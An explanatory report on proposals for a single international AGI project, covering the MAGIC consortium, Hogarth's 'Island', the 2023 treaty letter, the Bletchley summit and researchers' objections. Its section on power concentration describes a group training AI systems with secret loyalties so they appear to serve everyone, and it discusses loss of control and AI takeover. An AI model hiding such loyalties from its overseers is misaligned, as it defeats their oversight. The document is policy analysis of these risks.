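# How governments, AI companies, experts and the public have responded to proposals for a single international AGI project

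## What an exclusive international project is, and what counts as a response to it

An exclusive international project is a proposed body through which many states would jointly develop the most advanced artificial intelligence, while a treaty barred everyone else from developing it. No such body exists. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis) proposed one in October 2023, and several authors have since proposed their own versions. Governments, company heads, researchers and the public have mostly reacted to looser ideas about international cooperation on AI, which often go by the same names.

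### AGI, frontier AI and the compute threshold

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all intellectual work at least as well as people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mark Gubrud used the term in a 1997 paper and that Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. It adds that people now often use the term as shorthand for highly capable AI of various kinds.

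Papers that define AGI set different thresholds. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* requires a system to match the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive tasks. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adds that the system must do the work more cheaply than the relevant experts. A treaty banning the building of "AGI" would therefore begin to restrict development at quite different points depending on which definition it used. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field, is beyond all of these thresholds.

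Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, so the models it covers change as newer ones overtake them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "general-purpose" to mean able to perform a wide variety of tasks.

Nobody can test a system's abilities before it exists, so proposals for a ban tend to regulate something that goes into making it. One option is a compute threshold, which limits the total computation a developer may use to train a model, counted in single steps of arithmetic called floating-point operations (FLOP). Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would take about 32 years to reach that limit, and ten thousand such chips running at full speed would take a little over a day. Computing power appeals to regulators because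 chips are physical objects that inspectors can find, and because cloud companies already track how much their customers use. But Hausenloy and colleagues concede that better algorithms let developers reach a given ability with less computation. The threshold would therefore have to fall over time to keep restricting the same abilities.

People can also dispute the number itself. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), first posted before the UK's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, put 10<sup>24</sup> at around the size of ChatGPT. A cap at that level would now cover systems in everyday commercial use, and a person could object to that without objecting to having only one builder.

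### The race argument for a single builder

The case for a single developer starts from competition. Making a model safer takes time and often makes it less useful. For example, a model with no internet connection is easier to contain but less capable and harder to sell. Some researchers call this disadvantage a "safety tax". A developer that accepts it falls behind one that does not, so each has a reason to do less about safety than it would if it were alone, even when all of them would prefer a slower pace. Miotti found the same problem in the voluntary safety policies that companies were adopting in 2023, which allowed a company to set aside its own limits if it believed that a competitor was creating unacceptable danger. Under such a rule, a single firm with a reputation for recklessness could give all the others grounds to drop their limits.

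Merging competitors removes the rivalry among those who join but not with those who stay out, and advocates differ on how to deal with outsiders. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that a merged project far ahead of everyone else could take its time over safety when it needed to, because a small rival could not catch up even by ignoring safety altogether. Forethought wants the project to have at least a short-term monopoly, in law or in fact, and argues that being able to pause for even a few months while AI was rapidly improving could be hugely valuable. To get well ahead, its project would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, which Forethought accepts would bring AGI sooner.

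Hausenloy and colleagues want their consortium to stop whenever it cannot prove its systems safe and to wait for a breakthrough. A project that does this will lose any lead it has unless outsiders are legally barred from competing, so it has to rely on a ban rather than on speed.

The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that the ban covers every actor able to build AGI. If a capable state stays outside, the race continues between that state and the project, and Forethought itself lists racing or conflict with China among the drawbacks of a project that begins with the United States and its allies. The second is that someone should build AGI at all, since a ban with no exemption would end the race just as well. Advocates of an exempt builder answer that the world would want the medical and scientific results, and that learning to control powerful systems requires work on them.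 Someone can accept that racing is dangerous and still reject both of these claims.

Forethought lists concentration of power and reduced innovation as drawbacks of centralising development. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a unified project as one possible way out of a period of restrictions, but warns that the project could become powerful compared with any single member state.

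### Four proposals that public debate mixes up

Most international proposals for advanced AI come down to who may build, who may not, and who checks.

| Kind of proposal | Who may build beyond the limit | Who may not | Who inspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive international project | The joint body alone | Every company and state outside it, including its members' own national programmes | Member states check one another, or a separate agency does |
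| Non-exclusive joint project | The joint body, and anyone else who wants to | Nobody | Members oversee their own project; outsiders need no inspection |
| Prohibition treaty | Nobody | Everyone | A treaty organisation, or the states themselves |
| Oversight body | Companies and states that follow the rules | Only those that break the rules, if the body has powers to stop them | The body itself |

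Exclusive projects differ considerably in how they would keep others out. In the MAGIC design, signatory states verify one another's enforcement. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, described one facility that would house frontier training and a separate agency that would monitor everyone's computing, using chip imports as leverage. In Forethought's design, member countries would ban frontier training at home and shut countries that refused to stop out of AI-related trade. This would put heavy pressure on outsiders but would not prohibit frontier training worldwide.

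A non-exclusive joint project is closer to ordinary science policy. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a European institution that would research reliability, scale promising approaches into cutting-edge systems and collaborate with universities and industry. Chatham House, a London policy institute, suggests such an institution could broker researchers' access to leading companies' models, which assumes that those companies are still building them.

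Treaties to prohibit dangerous AI development can include elements of an exclusive project or lead to one. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a worldwide moratorium on such development. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), their treaty would also create an organisation for monitoring, enforcement and research. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would halt dangerous advances but allow today's safe applications. One of their conditions for ending the agreement, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, is the creation of a cautious, globally monitored development project. If everyone else remained restricted, the prohibition would become an exclusive project, which a supporter of the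 treaty may or may not want.

The usual model for an oversight body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A UN conference approved its statute in 1956, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 expanded its mandate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) collects the common criticisms of an "IAEA for AI": the IAEA has had trouble with enforcement, institutions move slowly compared with AI, private companies play a leading part in AI, and there has been no shared shock like Hiroshima. These criticisms apply at least as strongly to an exclusive project, because it would need a ban as well as inspections.

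### Why a "CERN for AI" need not be a monopoly

People use the label "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva, for different kinds of project. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), which still finds the idea ambiguous, says Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, publicly proposed it in 2017. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists versions that would supply computing to any large research project, pursue public goods such as clean energy, or study how to control AI. Miotti calls MAGIC a "CERN for AI", so the phrase can also mean a monopoly. Brundage leaves open whether such a project would consolidate AI development or exist alongside what companies already do.

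Without further detail, a call for a "CERN for AI" is evidence of support for pooling resources and little else, because CERN does not stop anyone else from doing physics. Under its *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), CERN's laboratories must cooperate as fully as possible with those of member states and try to avoid duplicating their research, which assumes that those laboratories continue their own research. The scientists who press hardest for an AI project faithful to the original CERN do not ask for exclusivity either. In *The European Commission is playing with words*, Hoos and Irgens identify six attributes behind CERN's success, including a binding treaty, independence from industry and physical concentration in one place, and none of the six is a ban on work elsewhere.

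### Kinds of response

A person or government endorses the exclusive design only if they approve of both a joint project to build AGI and a ban on anyone else building it. Weaker proposals, such as a joint laboratory or an inspectorate, are far easier to endorse because they don't require any company to stop its work. Support for a prohibition treaty is harder to classify, because such a treaty is stricter than an exclusive project and its supporters accept the ban but leave out the joint project.

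Rejections can also be narrow or wide. Someone who thinks a single builder would hold too much power rejects that design specifically, and may still want inspections or even a moratorium. A government that refuses any binding international control of AI rejects the exclusive project along with every other binding arrangement. This refusal matters in practice, because the government would have to change its mind before joining such a project. But it doesn't show what the government thinks of a monopoly compared with the other arrangements, and the government may never have looked at the proposal.

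Silence is the most common response and the hardest to interpret. It is evidence of someone's view only if supporters and opponents would have spoken up at different rates. If nine in ten officials who liked the idea would say nothing, and so would nine in ten who disliked it, an official's silence doesn't change the probability that they support it.

Many people have reasons for not responding that have little to do with the merits of a single project. Hausenloy and colleagues expressly left aside political feasibility and the laws a ban would need, so ministries had no detailed measure to accept or reject. Brundage thinks the biggest obstacle to real support for a "CERN for AI" is the lack of a detailed plan that addresses feasibility and the incentives of companies and states. Other bodies' mandates keep them from taking a position. More than 30 countries and international organisations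 nominated advisers to the report by Bengio and colleagues, but it makes no specific policy recommendations, so its lack of a verdict on a single project does not show what those governments want.

### A worked example

Suppose a minister says, "AI is too important to leave to a handful of companies. Our countries should pool their best scientists and their computing power in a CERN for AI, open to all who share our values." This statement is invented, but its wording is similar to real ones. *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment*, from the Centre for Future Generations, reports that Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, proposed pooling resources in a way "similar to the approach taken with CERN".

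The invented minister clearly supports a joint institution with shared staff and machines. The statement fits a non-exclusive project. It also fits an exclusive one, but only because the minister doesn't mention what happens to everyone else. The opening sentence need not mean closing the companies down, though it may sound like a threat to them, because a government can stop leaving AI to them by setting up a public competitor.

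The minister said nothing about inspection, so the minister might welcome or oppose an oversight body. It is also unclear whether the new centre would build frontier models. If it only studied the safety of other people's models, the minister could support both the centre and a prohibition treaty. If it trained models beyond the treaty's limit, it would conflict with the treaty unless the treaty made an exception for the centre, and a treaty with that exception is an exclusive project.

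On these words alone, the response counts as an endorsement of a weaker, related proposal. Ministers seldom add a sentence that would settle their position on the exclusive design, such as "No one should train such systems anywhere else," which would endorse it, or "our companies will remain free to compete," which would rule it out.

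## The 2023 consortium paper and its first readers

The idea of an exclusive project appeared in a Financial Times essay in April 2023, six months before anyone published a detailed design for one. Ian Hogarth, an investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups, had come to fear that a few private companies were racing to build what he called "God-like AI". In *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, Hogarth (2023) drew on the regulation of biology, where experiments that alter viruses face strict international rules and occasional moratoria, while new drugs go through clinical trials and then to a regulator. He wanted governments to treat attempts at God-like AI like the virus experiments and narrowly useful AI like the drugs.

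He called the resulting thought experiment "The Island". Experts trying to build God-like AI would work in one highly secure facility, cut off from outside networks. Every other attempt would be illegal, and a system could be released commercially only once it was provably safe. The proposal matches an exclusive project in everything except ownership. Hogarth did not say which states would run the Island, who would judge a proof of safety, or how anyone would catch a developer working elsewhere. He did cite CERN as a precedent for removing the profit motive from potentially dangerous research and giving the work to an intergovernmental organisation.

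It is hard to tell how much of this Hogarth was recommending. Towards the end of the essay he supports "a practical plan to transform these companies into a Cern-like organisation", and he urges the leading laboratories to coordinate more closely or even merge. He clearly wanted to combine the companies, including Anthropic, in which he was a small shareholder, but the only evidence that he wanted to outlaw everyone else is the thought experiment. Readers could easily think he was proposing something milder. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) summarised the essay as urging companies to fund more safety research, collaborate, and accept some kind of government oversight, none of which requires a monopoly.

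### The four features of MAGIC

On 13 October 2023, Hausenloy and colleagues published their design for a consortium that would be exclusive, safety-focused, secure and collective. Miotti, a co-author, was working at the time for Conjecture, an AI safety company, which also posted the paper on its website.

Some proposals of the period relied on testing models after training. Hausenloy and colleagues thought this was too late, because a system might improve rapidly during training, so somebody must be able to abort a run partway through. They conclude that all such work must happen in one centralised facility, with a moratorium everywhere else. The need to abort runs doesn't by itself justify this conclusion, since inspectors with the power to stop a run could, at least in principle, work inside several companies' data centres. The case for a single builder also depends on the argument about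 racing.

The paper suggests two compute thresholds. Developers above the lower one would face reporting duties and regular audits by their own governments. Governments would prohibit training above the higher one by default, and only MAGIC could go ahead. The suggested limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP was strict even in 2023. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train GPT-4, twenty times as much. No company could have trained another GPT-4 under this limit, while MAGIC's own experiments would have started with models of that level.

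Enforcement would begin with cloud companies, which rent out the computers that most AI developers use. Each member government would order the cloud companies on its territory to block any training run above the limit. According to the paper, these companies' existing usage records make new domestic monitoring unnecessary. That argument is weaker for a company like Google, which trains its models in its own data centres and would have to police itself.

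Hausenloy and colleagues did not expect cloud rules to be enough in the long run, so they added controls on hardware. Members would keep a directory of advanced AI chips and refuse to export the chips, their designs or the equipment for making them to states outside the treaty and to members that broke it. The authors quoted an estimate by Lennart Heim, who studies computing power and AI policy, that fewer than 100 actors, and probably about 30, could assemble enough chips to train a leading model. They expected this number to grow as chips became cheaper and more powerful.

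Inside the facility, researchers would first try to build systems that matched existing models and were provably safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly move on to more capable systems. If they failed, the rule to stop and wait would apply. The paper does not define proof or name who would judge it, and its authors concede that they lack substantial empirical evidence for safer designs. One approach they mention, Cognitive Emulation, tries to build systems with predictable limits by imitating human-like reasoning, and was Conjecture's own research programme. If no approach ever met the standard, the laboratory would sit idle and the members would in practice be living under a prohibition treaty.

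Security would be severe. Scientists would work in separate compartments under background checks and "lifestyle monitoring", face prison for disclosing secrets, and sign agreements not to do similar work after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore. To show that a large project can keep secrets, they point to the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak. This is a poor example, because Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed details of the bomb to the Soviet Union during the project.

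A leak might also do more damage than the theft of one model. If MAGIC found a way to get the same ability from a much smaller system, anyone who learned the method could use it to make the largest systems far more powerful. The paper therefore proposes that MAGIC vet its research before sharing it, even with researchers from member states.

Because of that caution, the project the paper proposes would be "collective" only in a limited sense. Many countries would join the ban, but few would take part in the most advanced research. A small country could join and give up the right to build without ever having a scientist on the project. In return, it would share in the results, starting with narrow scientific work such as extensions of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. These results cost almost nothing to copy, so every member could have them. Gains from general-purpose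 systems would come later and would need a mechanism for dividing them, which the paper does not design. It also does not set voting rules, so a government could not tell how much influence membership would bring.

Hausenloy and colleagues argue that such an institution has precedents, among them the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals damaging the ozone layer. The Protocol shows that states can agree to give up a technology. But companies had a safer substitute to sell, and nobody gave an international laboratory the sole right to keep making the old chemicals. A closer parallel, which they do not mention, is the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for an international authority to control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere. It failed because the Soviet Union would not accept it.

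The paper leaves political feasibility aside but sketches a route to MAGIC. The United States and a few other countries that host most of the advanced developers would each impose a national moratorium, and these would lead to a treaty and then to MAGIC. The paper presents MAGIC as one of several possible scenarios and does not claim that the world must adopt it. It also says that a scientific panel or an auditing body could work alongside MAGIC.

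### Who belonged to the "growing chorus"

Hausenloy and colleagues write that a "growing chorus" was calling for global governance of AI through international bodies. They name five people in a footnote: António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General; Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft; Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI; Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, in conversation with President Biden; and Hogarth. The claim is modest, since "international body" can mean almost anything. But it appears in the introduction to a proposal for a monopoly, and the paper does not explain what kind of body each of the five wanted.

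In *Secretary-General's remarks to the Security Council on Artificial Intelligence*, delivered on 18 July 2023 at the Council's first debate on AI, Guterres (2023) welcomed calls from some member states for a new UN entity to oversee the technology. He gave three possible models: the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for air travel, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research. The entity would gather expertise for governments and administer agreed arrangements for monitoring and governance. None of the three bodies builds the technology it deals with, and the last two do not inspect it as the IAEA does.

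In May 2023, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues had also asked mainly for inspection, proposing something like an IAEA for superintelligence. They mentioned, as one option, a government-led project that many existing efforts could join. That option goes some way towards MAGIC, but they did not ask governments to ban all other projects.

Sunak's position is less clear. The paper cites a June 2023 Financial Times report headed "Rishi Sunak to lobby Joe Biden for UK 'leadership' role in AI development". Miotti wrote in the TIME magazine essay *We Can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe* that world leaders were calling for "a 'CERN' or 'IAEA for AI'" and that Biden and Sunak had discussed such an organisation. This wording does not show whether they discussed a laboratory or an inspectorate, and discussing an organisation is weaker than calling for one. For Nadella, the paper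 cites only a podcast interview and does not describe what he proposed.

Hogarth is therefore the only one of the five with a documented interest in the exclusive design, and he had presented its most important element, the ban, as part of a thought experiment. The chorus did consist of prominent people who wanted some international institution for AI, but it is very weak evidence that any of them wanted a single builder. Miotti stretches the evidence further by referring to a "growing consensus" and then presenting MAGIC as a concrete form for it. A reader of TIME could reasonably have concluded that Biden, Sunak and Guterres were already discussing something close to MAGIC.

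### The missing consent of states and companies

The TIME essay came out in September 2023, about three weeks before the paper, so the earliest reactions to MAGIC were to a short magazine piece. The essay gave the main elements of the proposal: one secure facility, a ban on anyone else pursuing AGI, and a global limit on computing power. It also called for the United States and the United Kingdom to lead.

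On 23 September a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people interested in AI risk discuss policy, posted a link to the essay and asked for opinions. Peter (2023), in *We can Prevent AI Disaster Like We Prevented Nuclear Catastrophe*, accurately summarised it as a pause on all frontier development "except for one organization". The only reply came early the next morning from a user named Davidmanheim. He wrote that the key missing component was buy-in from the major countries and companies, and that the specific solution was not the problem.

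One reply does not show how common a view was, even on that forum. Davidmanheim did not reject the design. His objection would apply equally to a prohibition treaty or a strong inspectorate, since both need the same governments to agree. But he identified the gap that the authors acknowledged in October when they set feasibility aside. At least one other early reader did object to the design, arguing that no laboratory should be exempt from a limit on dangerous training.

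The October paper partly explains why countries would join. A state that would otherwise be "sidelined in a technology race" gains influence over the technology and a share of its benefits, while a state that stays out faces export controls on chips. These incentives are strongest for countries that could not build AGI anyway. The United States had most of the leading companies, so joining would have meant giving up its lead in exchange for safety and a share of what it might otherwise have owned. China was already subject to American restrictions on advanced chips, so the threat of export controls gave it less reason to join, though the prospect of lifting the existing restrictions might have given it more. The paper describes both powers championing the project but gives no reason tailored to either one's position.

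The paper contains very little about companies. Firms making narrow products, such as software for medical imaging, could carry on as before. The paper offers frontier companies nothing in return for leaving the frontier, and its enforcement plan works through their cloud suppliers instead of the companies themselves. Hogarth had given their position more thought. He believed that many people at the leading laboratories would welcome government intervention because they had found no way to slow down on their own, and he reminded OpenAI that its charter expressed a willingness to "merge and assist". Neither remark is a commitment by a company to stop, but they suggest a way companies might have agreed to a merger.

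### The companion paper and its timetable

In *Taking control*, Miotti turned the design into requests for the AI Safety Summit that the British government was to host at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The paper gave the consortium powers that it lacked in the October paper, where member states check one another's enforcement. MAGIC would set and revise the compute limits, certify the national regulators who supervise companies just below the limit, and work to prevent others from developing advanced AI illegally. It would also maintain emergency systems, which the paper calls a "kill switch", for halting a training run or withdrawing a model from use. Regulators would hold regular drills, such as having OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

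These powers make the proposal harder to accept for anyone worried about concentration of power. The only organisation allowed to build advanced AI would also set the limit on how much everyone else could build. It would have an interest in keeping that limit low to protect its monopoly, and no outside body would check whether a given reduction was needed for safety. Progress in algorithms is a reason to revise the limit often, but a separate agency could do that.

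The timetable was very fast. One major country would adopt a national cap and build its own emergency system, then draft a treaty and present it at a second summit six months after Bletchley. Within twelve months, most of the major AI powers would have signed. Diplomats would use sanctions, chip export controls and access to MAGIC's expertise to bring in reluctant countries. The draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, went online on the opening day of the Bletchley summit. It included protections for whistleblowers and a commitment to avoid an AI arms race.

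Miotti supplied wording for governments to adopt. They would commit "most urgently" to an international institution with an exclusive mandate for critical frontier research, and Britain would call a further summit to found it. The paper also set criteria for judging the first summit. It would be insufficient if it endorsed voluntary measures and let companies govern themselves. It would be adequate if it acknowledged the risk of extinction and agreed in principle to limit the scaling-up of AI systems, and excellent if it committed to concrete limits and to urgent work on an international organisation.

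### The October 2023 letter for an AI treaty

Two days before the summit, a larger and better-known group published its own request. Tolga Bilge, a forecaster and mathematics student, led the initiative with four colleagues from forecasting, computer security and AI risk management. PRWeb's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty* (2023) lists the most prominent signatories, including Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; Yi Zeng, a Chinese researcher who had recently briefed the Security Council on AI; the physicist Max Tegmark; the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus; and Bart Selman, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, Anthropic board member Luke Muehlhauser and Connor Leahy, the head of Conjecture, also signed.

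The text of the letter, *Urging an International AI Treaty*, asks for four things:

- internationally upheld limits on the computation used to train any AI model, which would fall over time as algorithms improved
- a "CERN for AI Safety", a shared laboratory for safety research that would also be a platform for developing safe AI cooperatively
- access to safe models through their programming interfaces, with capabilities held within estimated safe limits, to reduce the incentive to race
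- a commission to monitor compliance.

The letter includes most of the parts of MAGIC, but it does not give the laboratory a monopoly or exempt it from the compute limits. Taken literally, limits on "any given AI model" would bind the laboratory too, and the proposal would amount to a prohibition treaty, an oversight body and a joint research centre that stays below the limit. If negotiators later exempted the laboratory, the result would be an exclusive project. Supporters of either outcome could sign, and the signatures do not show how many preferred each.

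In the statements that PRWeb published with the announcement, the signatories tended not to favour a monopoly. Bengio wanted governments to agree that companies designing systems beyond some level of capability "should be demonstrably safe", which assumes that companies will go on designing them. Marcus again backed a CERN for AI, saying that the world might never get trustworthy AI without deep international collaboration. Geoffrey Odlum, a former American diplomat, compared the proposed treaty with those on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and called it feasible. He thought that only political will was lacking, which is close to Davidmanheim's complaint, but he put it more hopefully.

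The signatories signed as individuals, so Krakovna's and Muehlhauser's names are not evidence of what Google DeepMind or Anthropic thought. The list of notable signatories includes no serving minister or head of a leading AI company, the people whose agreement a treaty would have needed.

### What governments agreed at Bletchley

The letter had asked the summit to set up a working group to draft a blueprint for the treaty, but the summit did not set one up. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union supported the summit's main text, the Bletchley Declaration. Both the United States and China joined it, which was unusual for a statement on AI risk. The declaration recognises that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, but it does not propose a treaty, a limit on computing power, or a joint project to build AI.

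The closest thing to a joint project in the declaration is its support for an international network of scientific research on frontier AI safety. Such a network links existing researchers and institutes, but would not train frontier models or stop others from doing so. The declaration also gives frontier developers a particularly strong responsibility for making their systems safe, which implies that there will still be several developers. It allows that countries may regulate differently according to their laws and circumstances.

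The summit's other results were similar. Governments backed a shared report on the state of the science, led by Bengio, which grew into the *International AI Safety Report*. Britain turned the taskforce that Hogarth had chaired since the summer into an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models, most of them built by private companies. Hogarth was therefore working for the British government on something much closer to an inspectorate than to the Island he had imagined.

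On Miotti's scale, the Bletchley summit was less than adequate because the governments there neither named extinction as a risk nor agreed in principle to limit scaling. Their declaration did not mention a single international project, which is good evidence that no government made one a condition of signing but shows little about whether the 28 governments considered the idea or what they thought of it. Officials generally negotiate such declarations well before ministers arrive, so a letter published two days before the summit had almost no chance of changing the text, and a paper from mid-October had little more. A declaration that needs the agreement of both Washington and Beijing also tends to leave out anything that a signatory strongly opposes.

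Governments met again about six months later, in Seoul in May 2024. Under Miotti's timetable, they were to receive a draft treaty at around that time. The meeting's best-known result was a set of voluntary safety commitments from 16 AI companies.

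## Objections from researchers

Little published criticism of a single AGI project is about MAGIC itself. Most critics were writing about a merged American project, a research centre like CERN, or limits on the spread of AI in general. Some of their arguments are stronger when applied to a worldwide monopoly, and others are weaker.

### An exempt laboratory could be as dangerous as any other

The case for banning AGI development rests largely on the claim that developers don't know how to build it safely. If that is true of OpenAI, it is also true of an international consortium. Guards and isolated networks help only if they can contain a system that may be more capable than the people who designed those safeguards.

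One early reader of Miotti's draft treaty used this argument to defend leaving MAGIC out of it. If the compute limit is so low that crossing it is certainly safe, the reader wrote, governments will want to cross it for their own important projects. If it is high enough that nobody can be sure, the consortium cannot safely cross it either. The reader also thought an exemption would be hard to defend in public, because people can accept a rule without exceptions, even one that delays a cure for cancer, but have much less reason to accept that a technology might kill everyone and a more responsible group should build it anyway.

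The draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, contains no such exemption. States would prohibit the development, possession and use of any system above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, for civilian or military purposes, and would also ban AGI and superintelligence by name. Developers above a lower threshold of 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP would have to show that they followed safeguards such as security requirements and outside audits. This goes further than the MAGIC paper, which restricted new training runs. Taken literally, the ban on possession and use would have forced OpenAI to withdraw GPT-4, which was already far over the limit.

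Although the treaty leaves out the consortium, Miotti had not given up on it. The treaty's introduction calls the MAGIC proposal "concrete and promising", though it mentions only a body that would oversee a moratorium, not one that would build AI. Article VI commits states to negotiate an international agency, which would enforce the treaty, adjust the thresholds and research highly powerful systems. The agency could lift the main threshold if it found "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy AGI and superintelligence. It is unclear whether everyone could then build such systems or only the agency. If only the agency could, the treaty would still lead to an exclusive project, but more slowly. It is also unclear how the agency would gather its evidence while every member had to prohibit the systems in question.

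MAGIC's main answer to the objection is its rule to stop whenever it cannot prove its systems safe. The exemption would add little danger while the laboratory was only trying to make safer versions of existing models. The danger would come with the first system more capable than any before it, because the scientists would have to predict its behavior from that of weaker systems. Hausenloy and colleagues themselves note that current models have shown unexpected abilities, some of which became known only after millions of people had used the models. A sealed laboratory would not have all those users to find its mistakes, although its mistakes would also reach fewer people.

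Even without a reliable test, a single builder might be safer than many because it would make fewer attempts. Suppose each training run beyond the limit has an independent 1 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. If competing companies carry out fifty runs, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or just under 40 per cent. If a consortium carries out two, the chance is about 2 per cent. These figures are invented, but they illustrate a possibility that the reader's dilemma leaves out, which is that crossing the limit is neither certainly safe nor certainly fatal.

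The case for MAGIC looks much weaker if each run is very dangerous. If each run has a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, two runs have a 75 per cent chance, and a ban with no exemption is far safer. The runs also may not be independent. If every developer relies on a training method with the same hidden flaw, reducing the number of runs lowers the risk by less than this calculation implies.

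This objection is therefore decisive against any exclusive project for people who think that each attempt would probably fail and that no test could reveal the failure in advance. For less pessimistic people, much depends on who decides whether a system is safe. A laboratory set up to build AGI would be under pressure to approve its own work, and a separate body with the power to refuse permission would reduce that pressure.

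Some opposition is conditional. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls for an agency like the IAEA instead of a joint laboratory. It argues that political agreement should come first and create the conditions for technical work, as it did with the treaties protecting the ozone layer. Its author would still be happy to support a joint project if it were part of a credible package that included a pause, and if Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all became part of the project.

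### One builder would hold too much power

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would happen if the United States and its allies merged their AGI efforts. Unlike MAGIC, such a project would leave China outside as a competitor. The paper describes it as very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but its best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power.

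Forethought argues that with no Western competitors, the project would control more resources, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise or motive to expose wrongdoing. Competition also gives companies reason to sell better products sooner and to more people, while a monopoly could keep its best systems for itself and leave the rest of the world with less powerful AI. Forethought also expects a single project to become more closely tied to the US government than any one of several projects would, partly because the president would have to divide his or her attention among several.

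The worst outcome would be a coup by a small group inside the project. The group could train the project's AI systems to have what Forethought calls secret loyalties, so that they served the group while appearing to serve everyone. Independent experts might catch this, but a monopoly would leave fewer of them. An essay at Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, makes a related objection to a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. It argues that democracy depends on spreading power out, and that secretive, centralised development concentrates it. That essay, too, is about an American national project.

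The loss of competitors would be more severe under MAGIC, a worldwide monopoly, than under a Western one, which would still have Chinese rivals. MAGIC's ties to Washington would be less of a concern. In its later work on an international project, Forethought argues that such a project would constrain any one country more than an American government project would, and so lower the risk of an AI-enabled dictatorship. But those constraints work only if the other members can stop the strongest one. Hausenloy and colleagues set no voting rules, and a country that hosted MAGIC's only facility could seize it by force, regardless of the treaty's ownership terms.

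Another part of the 2024 argument applies only while China stays outside the project. Forethought expects a merged Western project to push China to speed up its own work and try harder to steal model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. This would cancel much of the benefit of ending competition among Western companies. China would have less reason to do either if it were a founding member of the consortium.

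Hausenloy and colleagues, writing a year before Forethought, compare MAGIC with existing arrangements, in which a few companies develop AI in private and poorer countries have great difficulty influencing them. A consortium with many member states might give those countries more say. Forethought accepts that the harm from centralising depends on how concentrated power would be without it. But even a handful of companies can expose one another's failures and compete for customers, which a single project cannot do.

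A central project could be designed to limit the problem. Forethought suggests that it might do only the initial training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Rules could also restrict the project's right to make money, buy advertising, invest in the media or lobby politicians. MAGIC could adopt all of these measures without giving up its monopoly on training.

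These rules would be hard to enforce once the project is powerful. Unlike a company with competitors, a monopoly could stop selling its best model without losing customers to rivals. Forethought has seen no plan it considers nearly robust enough, and asks what would stop a powerful project from ignoring the checks on it. An international project could put some of those checks outside its control. For example, member states could keep the chips in several countries, so that no one government could run the best models alone. That would make a takeover harder, but a coalition of members could still attempt one.

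An exclusive project unavoidably concentrates some power, because nobody else may build AGI. Whether that is acceptable depends on how it compares with the danger of losing control of AI. Forethought's researchers put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues unintended goals below 10 per cent, which is lower than many others' estimates, and they acknowledge that this danger could be large enough to reverse their conclusion. Someone who thinks such a catastrophe is much more likely could accept their analysis of power and still prefer a monopoly.

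### A multinational body would be slow and leaky

International organisations must satisfy many governments, each of which may want its own people on the staff. Forethought expects an international project to be more bureaucratic than an American one. As a result, it might fall behind its competitors, or its incompetence might lead to bad outcomes, including an AI takeover.

Falling behind matters less to an exclusive project, because the consortium has no competitors if the ban works, and its founders want it to go slowly anyway. Speed becomes important again if someone secretly evades the ban, since that rival could catch up while the official laboratory spends ten years on one step. Incompetence is a more serious problem under a monopoly, because nobody else is allowed to do the work better or show where the official laboratory has gone wrong.

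Hausenloy and colleagues concede part of this objection, writing that centralising safety research could be inefficient and that a variety of groups would probably make faster progress. They suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, and note that researchers would not all have to move to one place. They admit that this would make security and control harder.

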